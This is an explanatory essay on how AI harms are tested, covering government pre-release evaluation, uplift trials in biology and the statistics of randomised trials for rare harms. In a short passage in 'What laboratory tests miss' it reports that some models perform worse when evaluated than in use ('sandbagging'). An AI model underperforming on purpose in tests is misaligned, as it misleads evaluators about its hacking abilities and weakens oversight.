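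Government testers could provide such a check, though they mostly rely on agreements with developers. In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations.

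An executive order President Trump signed in June added a scheme for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, helps set a secret benchmark and decides which models reach it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, receive them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised the scheme in August and that it remains voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

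Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before deployment. But no law requires companies to give it their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the Institute before release. It reversed that request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

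Companies can also rewrite their own conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic first promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic changed the policy substantially in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the official who led the rewriting acknowledged a move away from "hard commitments" but pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise them. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

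Release conditions can be ambiguous even when they don't change. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of failing to apply safeguards that its own framework required for a coding model with "high" hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

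Defenders of early testing can fairly answer that these are enforcement failures, which legislation could address, but a compulsory test would still have to measure the right thing.

### What laboratory tests miss

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models behave in tests and in use. The gap is partly due to the design of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, so a high score may exaggerate its ability.

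A harmful model can also score well on tests. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Testers can't foresee every use that millions of people will find for a system, and a red team that finds no weakness may have had too little time or access.

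Another difficulty is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In experiments, some have performed worse when evaluated than in other settings, which researchers call "sandbagging". If a model does badly on a hacking test but hacks well after release, the test makes it look safer than it is.

Other harms depend partly on how people use the model. No test of the chatbot by itself could have revealed the harm in the Turkish maths trial. Dependence, loss of skill and changes in institutions also come from how people adapt to a system, and even a good trial would miss some of these.

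Developers' frameworks mostly cover weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour, so a company could meet every condition in a typical framework and still release a product that makes teenagers lonelier. Exceptions include OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

These objections are convincing for social harms, but they don't make field experiments a good way to test whether a model can help with weapons. If a hacking test is unreliable, the developer should improve it or hold the model back for longer. Giving the model to 20,000 consenting volunteers would reveal very little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

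### Randomised studies of dangerous skills

A human uplift study measures how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Like a randomized field experiment, it uses random assignment and a control group, but researchers can run it before the model is released, in a closed laboratory and on a safer substitute for the dangerous task.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone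 in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represented "dual-use" work, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raised it to about 17%.

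Hong and colleagues then combined results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even if they didn't finish. The trial is fairly good evidence that these models did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed, but its results are consistent with either no effect or a doubling.

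Leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so someone who looked only at the scores could have expected a much larger effect than the experiment found. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers from the models for some tasks, and those with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. These findings should interest both sides, because only an experiment with people could produce them, and this one did so without waiting for anyone to misuse a released model.

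The reassurance is limited, however. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable. The participants were novices working alone for eight weeks, whereas a hostile group might have trained scientists, more money and several years. Researchers can hardly recruit people who want to cause harm, so they have to guess how well students represent them.

Eight weeks of laboratory work would also not fit into the 30 days that the American scheme allows for government access. Computer-based studies are easier to organise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written and multiple-choice tasks to ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, and longer coding tasks to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. Researchers could repeat such a study more easily for each new model, but it leaves out the manual skill that laboratory work requires.

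## How rare a harm a trial can detect

Only nine of the biology trial's 153 participants completed the core tasks, too few to distinguish a doubling from no effect. Field experiments on AI have the same difficulty with serious harms, which are usually rare. Researchers can calculate before a trial how many people they need to detect a harm of a given frequency, and the number is often far more than they can recruit.

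### False alarms and missed effects

A randomised trial of an AI companion might count how many people have a mental-health crisis. If the companion has no effect, the group given it may still have more crises by chance, and the researchers may report a harm that doesn't exist (a false alarm). If the companion does cause crises, chance may hide the increase (a missed effect). Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size they planned for. The trial then has 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

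Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people harmed without the AI, and p₂ is the share harmed with it. The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the accepted risk of a missed effect and is 0.84 for 20%. If the companion doubles crises from 1 to 2 per 1,000 people, then

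n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

so the trial needs about 47,000 people in all. With 1,000 in each group, the researchers would expect one crisis without the companion and two with it, which nobody could distinguish from luck. With 23,500 in each, they would expect about 24 and 47, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

The number of people a trial needs depends more on the absolute difference in risk than on the ratio. If a harm doubles from 10% to 20%, about 200 people per group are enough to detect it. Interval cancers affected fewer than two in 1,000 women, which helps to explain why the Swedish breast-screening trial enrolled more than 100,000.

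The usual error rates, 5% for false alarms and 20% for missed effects, imply that a false alarm is four times as serious as a missed effect. Naqvi and colleagues trace this ratio to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who offered it as a reasonable default for behavioural research, not a universal rule. In a safety trial it may be the wrong way round, since a needless warning about a chatbot could do less damage than an unnoticed harm. Gan (2025) explains in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* that researchers may choose a more lenient threshold when missed effects worry them more. If the companion trial swapped the two rates, it would need about 25,600 people per group instead of 23,500, and it would miss one real doubling in twenty instead of one in five. When there was no effect, it would raise a false alarm one time in five instead of one in twenty.

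Published effects from small trials also tend to be exaggerated, because an effect has to look big in a small study to be statistically significant. Naqvi and colleagues cite a review of research on training health professionals in which the median study had 25 participants and only about one study in five had enough power to detect even a large effect.

### Assigning whole schools or clinics

These numbers assume that chance assigns each person separately, not in whole schools, where pupils resemble one another. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between schools rather than within them. Researchers multiply the number of people they would otherwise need by the design effect:

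design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each cluster. With clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.99. The companion trial would then need about 46,800 people per group instead of 23,500.

A correlation of 0.01 is fairly low. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20. At 0.05, a trial of an AI tutor in sixty schools of 500 pupils would have a design effect of about 26, so its 30,000 pupils would provide as much information as about 1,160 pupils assigned separately. Choosing bigger schools would hardly help, because at this correlation a school never provides more information than 20 separately assigned pupils (1/0.05), however many attend it. The ministry would have to add schools.

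*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* reviews further adjustments for clusters of unequal size, dropouts and stepped rollouts. But these adjustments need figures from earlier trials, which often don't report them. China's experimental bases could help researchers everywhere by publishing the correlations they find within clusters.

### No errors in 250 cases

Sometimes a study records no harm. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed how to interpret such results after surgeons began claiming that their series of keyhole operations had caused no deaths or complications. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no event in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. Statisticians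 call this the rule of three, and it works well when n is above 30.

For 250 cases without an error, the limit is

3 / 250 = 1.2%

so if physicians had found nothing wrong with the first 250 renewals in Utah's prescription pilot (in fact they questioned about 9% of those the AI recommended), the AI could still have been making 1,200 errors in every 100,000.

The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed the event if it had happened. If a treatment reportedly caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and similar to future ones.

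Drug regulators accept these limits. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed with American and Japanese regulators, covers drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Under it, regulators expect about 1,500 people to take such a drug before approval, usually including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the regulator can be reasonably sure only that the yearly rate is no more than 3%. Regulators do not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death to show that it is safe.

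### Psychosis, mania and suicidal planning among ChatGPT users

Some of the most serious harms attributed to chatbots occur at rates around or below the drug regulators' limit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The table applies these shares to the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial and to the 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

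| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Expected among 981 people | Chance of no case among 981 | Expected among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.7 | 50% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 | 23% | 1.8 million |

The trial had nine groups of about 109 people, so one would expect less than one-tenth of a case of psychosis or mania per group in a week. Even if one version of ChatGPT had tripled the rate, the researchers would almost certainly have missed the increase.

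The last column is a rough guide, because it combines shares from October 2025 with a user total from September 2026. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that its detection system produces false positives. It also warns that the categories overlap, so the two rows can't be added together. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anybody's distress. Many of these people would have been ill or suicidal without it, so a comparison group is necessary.

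If exposure to a chatbot doubled the 0.07% share, a trial would need about 33,600 people per group to detect the increase. If exposure raised the share by a tenth, to 0.077%, the trial would need about 2.35 million per group. Among 1.2 billion users, even that smaller rise would mean 84,000 more people every week. A government could hardly recruit so many volunteers, but a company with a very popular chatbot could give different versions to randomly chosen users.

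False positives make a harm even harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot doubles the true rate from 7 to 14 per 10,000, and the detection system also wrongly flags 10 people per 10,000 in both groups. The measured rate then goes from 17 to 24, which is less than a doubling, and the number of people needed per group rises from 33,600 to about 65,500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains that random errors of this kind usually make a harm look smaller than it is.

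### One trial of 30,000 people

China's programme reports about 30,000 participants, spread over more than 2,000 scenarios. Suppose a government instead put 30,000 people into a single randomised trial, with 15,000 in each group. With 80% power at the 5% level, this hypothetical trial could detect roughly the following increases.

| Rate of harm without AI | Detectable rate with AI, if chance assigns individuals | Detectable rate with AI, if chance assigns clusters of 100 (correlation 0.01) |
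|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| 1% | 1.35% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.31% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.13% |

A trial like this would work very well for a harm that already affects one person in ten, because it would detect a rise of one percentage point. For a harm that affects one in 10,000, the AI would have to make it about eight times as common for the trial to detect the change. The formula is less accurate with so few cases, so the last row is approximate. If the harm never occurs without AI, and none of the 15,000 people with AI suffers it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 for its rate among people with AI.

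### Vulnerable groups and long lists of outcomes

An average over 30,000 people can hide harm to a small group, such as people who have had a psychotic episode. If they make up 5% of the trial, there are 750 of them in each half. Suppose 2% of them would have a crisis without the AI. The trial would have 80% power to detect a harm only if the AI raised the rate to about 4.6%. If the AI doubled the rate to 4%, the trial would have a 38% chance of missing the harm.

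A trial that recruited only such people could detect that doubling with about 2,300 participants in total, because crises are much more common among them. But this trial is also the hardest to justify to an ethics committee.

Showing that AI harms one group more than another also takes more participants. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* describes a hypothetical cancer trial that needs 120 patients per group to detect the treatment's overall effect, but 449 per group to detect that it works only for patients with high-grade tumours. With 120 per group, the trial would miss that difference slightly more than half the time. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* therefore warns that tests for such differences can give "a false sense of consistency". For instance, the finding that flattery affected people with weak social ties no more than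 others could reflect a lack of statistical power.

If researchers respond by measuring everything from sleep to school attendance in every group they can think of, the long list of outcomes will produce false alarms, as in the example of the Chinese city that measured 20. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of outcomes, so researchers with 20 outcomes would test each at 0.25%. In the companion trial with 23,500 people per group, that would cut the power to detect a doubling from 80% to about 41%. Restoring 80% power would take around 44,700 people per group.

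A reasonable compromise is to name one or two grave harms beforehand, enroll enough people to detect them, and treat any other bad result as a reason for further study. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* similarly recommends that researchers choose a few subgroups for strong reasons and plan a new trial for any that seem to respond differently.

### Early warning measures

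A trial can be much smaller if it measures something that happens sooner or more often than the harm. Medical researchers call this a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure for strokes. In the companion trial, the researchers might ask about sleep. With about 3,800 people per group, they could detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of people sleeping badly.

OpenAI uses a different surrogate, the quality of its model's replies. Clinicians compared replies to 677 challenging mental-health conversations and found 39% fewer undesired replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. A few hundred conversations were enough because OpenAI had picked difficult ones, in which bad replies are common. These tests also don't require anyone to be in distress.

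A surrogate can improve while the harm gets worse. A gentler chatbot might give better replies, and those replies might keep a suicidal person talking to it all night instead of ringing a friend. Drug regulators are wary of surrogates too. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, a drug may need a larger safety study if researchers have shown its benefit only on a surrogate. Surrogates are more useful for detecting possible harm than for showing that there is none. A rise in lost sleep is a good reason to pause and investigate, but steady sleep doesn't rule out a rare crisis.

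### Pooled trials and incident reports

Several small trials can together have the power of a large one. If each of China's 92 experimental bases ran the same companion trial with about 510 people, assigned individually, the programme would have the 47,000 people needed to detect a rise in crises from 1 to 2 per 1,000. The bases would have to use the same product, define a crisis in the same way and report every result, including unfavourable ones.

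They would also have to combine the results properly. Simply adding up the cases can reverse the answer, as in these invented trials.

| Trial | Crises with AI | Crises without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed teenagers | 12 of 100 (12%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| General adults | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Both added together | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) |

The AI group did worse in both trials, but adding the results together makes AI look protective because most people without AI were distressed teenagers. Hammad and colleagues call this way of combining trials "crude pooling" and the reversal Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compare the groups within each trial and then average the differences.

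Even pooled trials are usually too small to detect harms that affect one person in 100,000, so someone has to watch for incidents after release. Monitoring covers everybody who uses the product, including people who would never join a trial. It was the source of OpenAI's estimates of psychosis and suicidal planning, and it can also reveal how a harm happens. If a man dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the transcript may show that the chatbot encouraged him.

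A count of such deaths is much harder to interpret. If 1.8 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, some will die whatever the chatbot does, and many deaths will never be reported to the company or a regulator. Nobody can calculate the extra risk from the chatbot without knowing how many deaths went unreported and how many to expect among similar people who don't use it.

Medicine has a partial solution. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. Because some patients would develop liver problems anyway, the plan also included a similar number of patients as a concurrent comparison, and 10,000 more from another period to increase the power. A regulator could similarly compare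 the hospital records of patients who use an AI prescription service with those of people who renew their prescriptions through a clinic. This would be a quasi-experiment, because the patients would have chosen the service themselves, but it could be large enough to find harms that no affordable trial would.

### Harms within reach

Randomised trials are best at finding harms that are common, quick, measurable and individual, such as lower marks. Every pupil has a mark, so researchers don't have to wait for a rare event. Naqvi and colleagues calculate that 63 pupils per group are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. By the same formula, detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 per group. Trials can also detect wrong diagnoses, missed doses and needless bail if they happen often enough, and modest changes in loneliness if people's answers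 reflect how lonely they are.

How quickly a harm appears matters because following participants is expensive and some of them drop out. A trial can detect a harm that takes a year to appear, just as interval cancers in Sweden could be detected after two years, but only if the researchers can keep most of the participants and a control group for that long.

The harm must also fall mainly on the people who receive the AI, so that the control group is largely unaffected. If a chatbot makes a pupil worse at algebra, for example, her marks fall but those of pupils in control schools do not. If the harm spreads through a school, researchers can assign whole schools, and if it spreads through a town, they can assign whole towns. But assigning larger groups leaves fewer of them to compare and increases the design effect.

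## Harms that a trial misses whatever its size

Adding participants makes a trial's estimate more precise, but it doesn't change what the trial compares. If an AI system also harms the control group, or causes harm after the researchers stop measuring, a trial of ten million people can miss the harm as easily as a trial of a hundred.

### Gains at other people's expense

In a 2021 experiment on 480,948 new job seekers, an online labour market gave half of them, chosen by lottery, a program that suggested corrections to the writing in their profiles. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports that those given the program were 8% more likely to find work than the others, and that employers were just as satisfied with them. But when an employer with one vacancy picks the applicant with the tidier profile, somebody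 else doesn't get the job. Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this loss, but they expect it to be small, and perhaps even welcome, because the newcomers were competing with established workers. Another half a million participants would have made the 8% estimate more precise without showing how many other people missed out.

Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) designed an experiment to measure such losses, reported in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* The French government was paying private agencies to give unemployed young graduates intensive help with finding work. The researchers first assigned 235 local labour markets by lottery to have none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of their eligible job seekers offered the help. A second lottery within each market chose which job seekers received the offer. The researchers could then compare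 job seekers without the offer in markets where their rivals had it with those in markets where nobody did.

The research network J-PAL gives the results after eight months in *job placement and displacement*. Job seekers with the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than their neighbours without it. Those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in towns without the programme. The benefit compared with having no programme was therefore

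2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 percentage points

which is too small to distinguish from zero. A trial with both groups in the same towns would have reported the 2.5. In the most competitive job markets, the neighbours' loss was 7.7 points, and after a year even the advantage over neighbours had gone. Nearly 30,000 people took part, about as many as China's whole programme reports, but the researchers could detect the displacement only because some towns had no programme at all.

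AI can also help its users at other people's expense. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a tool that writes cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. The site gave the tool to some paying members in April 2023. Access seems to have made them about 5% more likely to hear back from an employer, though this estimate is not robust. Total hiring didn't change. The average job attracted 51 applications, so users could have gained at the expense of many other applicants.

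The tool also made careful letters less valuable. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on applicants' reputation scores, which could make it harder for newcomers to get started.

Spillovers can also be good. In a negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people without AI did better when other participants delegated their negotiating to an AI. When the AI only gave advice, its users often changed or ignored the offers it suggested, and the benefit to people without AI disappeared. A trial that only compared users with non-users would have understated the benefit of the negotiating AI.

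The best remedy is to copy the French design and randomly assign how much AI each town gets. This suits harms that stay local. For example, if pupils compete for 100 places at a town's selective school, an AI tutor may only change who gets them, and comparing towns would reveal that.

Randomising by town is much less suitable for a national or global market. In slides from 2012, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues asked whether they had chosen the right labour market, since the graduates in their trial might also be competing with people outside the programme. In a very large market, the losses may be real but spread too thinly to detect. A programmer in Leeds competes with programmers in Bangalore, so randomising British towns would miss many of the people who lose work. Trials can also miss how firms respond to each other. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports that AI raised sales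 in experiments on a global shopping platform, but the experiments could not capture how competitors might change their prices or advertising in response.

### Missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US cited in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the shortfall came from employers not hiring workers, rather than from workers losing their jobs.

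A trial that compares workers within one firm could not detect a drop in that firm's hiring caused by AI. Suppose a law firm gives an AI assistant to half of its lawyers, chosen by lottery. They work faster, and nobody loses a job, but the following spring the firm hires four trainees instead of ten. The cut affects the whole firm, so it creates no difference between the lawyers with the assistant and those without it. The six people the firm would otherwise have hired don't appear in the data.

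AI may not be the main cause of the national shortfall. The report's researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. But other figures suggest that AI played a part. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3–8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

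In October 2026, though, the rate of job openings reached 4.6%, the highest since May 2024, with finance and professional services leading the increase (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026). One month of openings is weak evidence against a three-year decline, especially as the hiring rate held steady. Still, the conflicting evidence shows how hard it is to identify a cause when the whole country is exposed. The most practical approach is probably a quasi-experiment that compares occupations or regions where employers adopted AI at different speeds, using several years of data from before adoption.

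### Skills and institutions that weaken slowly

People who work with AI can lose a skill without anyone noticing until the AI is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and a lottery decided which days it was used.

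| Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| In the three months before the AI arrived | 28.4% |
| In the three months after, on days without AI | 22.4% |
| In the three months after, on days with AI | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop is alarming because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers.

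However, the study was observational and had no clinics without AI for comparison. Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022. This freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, but Budzyń and colleagues could not adjust for everything and call for randomised studies.

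If the AI did cause the fall, comparing only days with AI and days without it would overstate the AI's benefit. In the table, that comparison shows an improvement of 2.9 points. Yet detection on days with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference is not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that published trials have exaggerated the benefits of AI in this way, because the doctors in their control groups were already used to working with it.

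The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians. A more reassuring Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, and afterwards did no worse without it than at the start.

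Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This is plausible, but hospitals don't usually plan to stop using it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained an average of 17 months' practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

All of these doctors had first learned to do colonoscopies without AI. The position paper *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* warns of "never-skilling", in which clinicians depend on AI before they have mastered the basics. It recommends regular practice with the AI off. Hospitals could test their doctors' skills in these sessions, but they would also need a comparison group of doctors who work without AI the rest of the time.

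Long follow-up could catch delayed harms, but it is hard to imagine keeping a group of children away from AI for ten years. Delaying access would be more realistic. A city could choose half of its five-year-olds by lottery to get an AI companion now and give the other half the same companion two years later. Researchers could then compare the two groups' friendships at fifteen. This would show whether starting early does lasting harm, but not what effect a whole childhood with AI has.

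Institutions are harder to study because they behave differently when they know a trial will end. A school that has an AI tutor for one year will keep its remedial teachers. If the tutor becomes permanent, the school may let them go, and a failure or price rise would then do much more damage. Following the school's pupils for longer would not reveal this unless the school believed the tutor was permanent. Researchers could instead visit places that adopted AI years ago, count the staff who can still do the work without it, and switch the system off for a day to see what happens.

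### Control groups that already use AI

ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, so many people in a control group will already be using AI. If AI affects everyone equally and works only through a person's own use, then

measured difference = (share using AI in the treatment group − share using AI in the control group) × effect of using it

Suppose 90% of pupils given an AI tutor use it, and 60% of pupils in the control group use a similar chatbot at home. The trial will measure only 30% of the effect of using AI, compared with 90% if nobody in the control group used it. Detecting an effect a third as large takes about nine times as many pupils, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the two shares are equal, the trial can't detect the effect, however many pupils take part.

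Even with nine times as many pupils, the trial would measure AI's effect only on those who use it because the researchers provided it. The keenest users, who may also be the most at risk of dependence, would have found a chatbot anyway. They would use AI in both groups, so comparing the groups would not show how it affects them.

Cui and colleagues studied an AI writing tool that Freelancer.com introduced in 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Any freelancer could already use GPT-4 for $20 a month. Cui and colleagues assumed that its effect had levelled off by the time the tool appeared, and they offer some evidence for this. Their results therefore show the effect of adding a second AI tool to a market that already had one.

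Withdrawal trials, in which people stop using AI for a time, are the best way to measure its effects on individuals, but they can't recreate a society without AI. Somebody who gives up ChatGPT for a fortnight still competes for jobs with people who use it and still deals with employers who have stopped trusting cover letters. Measuring these wider effects requires records made before AI spread, such as old exam results and hiring data. Governments can still collect such records for AI products that hardly anyone uses yet.

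### Systems that change faster than trials

METR, the evaluation organisation, reported in November 2026 that AI's time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. Over a trial, the best systems' time horizon therefore grows by a factor of

2^(length of the trial in months / 3.6)

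| Time since the trial began | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 100 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times |

If the trend continues, a two-year trial that starts with a system that can do one-hour tasks will end when the best systems can do tasks of about 100 hours. If the results take another year to publish, the figure will by then be about 1,000 hours.

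Some social effects may change much less than AI capabilities do. A chatbot that can program for a week may be no more flattering than its predecessor, and a pupil who copies its answers will probably still learn too little. But a system that can do a clerk's work for a fortnight could affect employment very differently from one that drafts emails.

Researchers can use the same software version throughout a trial or let the supplier update it. If they keep the same version, the results are clear but apply to an old product. Pedersen and colleagues, for example, used version 2 of their software from November 2021 to June 2025 and published the results a year later. Updates keep the trial relevant, but if pupils' marks fall in the second year, it is hard to tell which version was responsible.

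A better approach is to test a class of systems that share the feature suspected of causing harm. The Turkish maths trial did something like this when it compared a chatbot that gave answers with one that gave hints. That distinction will still make sense after GPT-4 is obsolete, and a school could check it on a new model with a trial of a few weeks.

Researchers have to define carefully the class of systems that a trial covers. The program that van Inwegen and colleagues studied and the one on Freelancer.com both count as AI writing assistance. The first only suggested corrections to people's own writing, and employers were no less satisfied with workers who had used it. The second wrote the whole cover letter, which made letters a worse guide to whom to hire. A regulator who had tested only the first and approved "AI writing assistance" would have approved the second by mistake. A trial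 of an existing class also cannot reveal harms from abilities that no system has yet.

### Harms that a government doesn't count

Researchers can compare only the outcomes they record, and the government running an experiment usually helps choose them. It may be reluctant to measure surveillance, fear of speaking out, or the loss of any way to challenge a decision, and may even count some of these as successes.

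China's 2025 guidelines for AI social experiments set out the principles that AI should respect people's freedom and property, that somebody should be accountable when it fails, and that people who can't use it should have an alternative. But none of the suggested indicators measures whether residents still feel free to criticise officials, or how many people get a wrong decision reversed. The guidelines suggest using data from monitoring public opinion to assess satisfaction with public services. This measure will improve if residents stop complaining because they realise that officials are reading their posts.

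Some Chinese institutions are developing AI to detect discontent. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026), which summarises an article from the China Media Project, describes a patent from the Fujian Police Academy for a system that would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to spot protests early. A university in Chongqing has developed a system that monitors petitioners (people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities) for strong emotions in their faces and voices, and alerts the police. It is unclear how many such systems will come into use, and AsiaNews does not connect them with the experimental bases.

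Suppose a city installed a system like this in half of its petition offices, chosen by lottery, and petitions there fell by 20%. Officials might conclude that residents had become more content, but residents might instead have become afraid to petition. Adding more offices to the trial would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help officials tell which explanation was right.

Democracies can make the same mistake. If a welfare agency automates its decisions and appeals fall by half, the new system may be more accurate, or the appeal button may be hard to find. The agency could find out by having independent experts check a random sample of refusals and timing how long the wrong ones take to correct.

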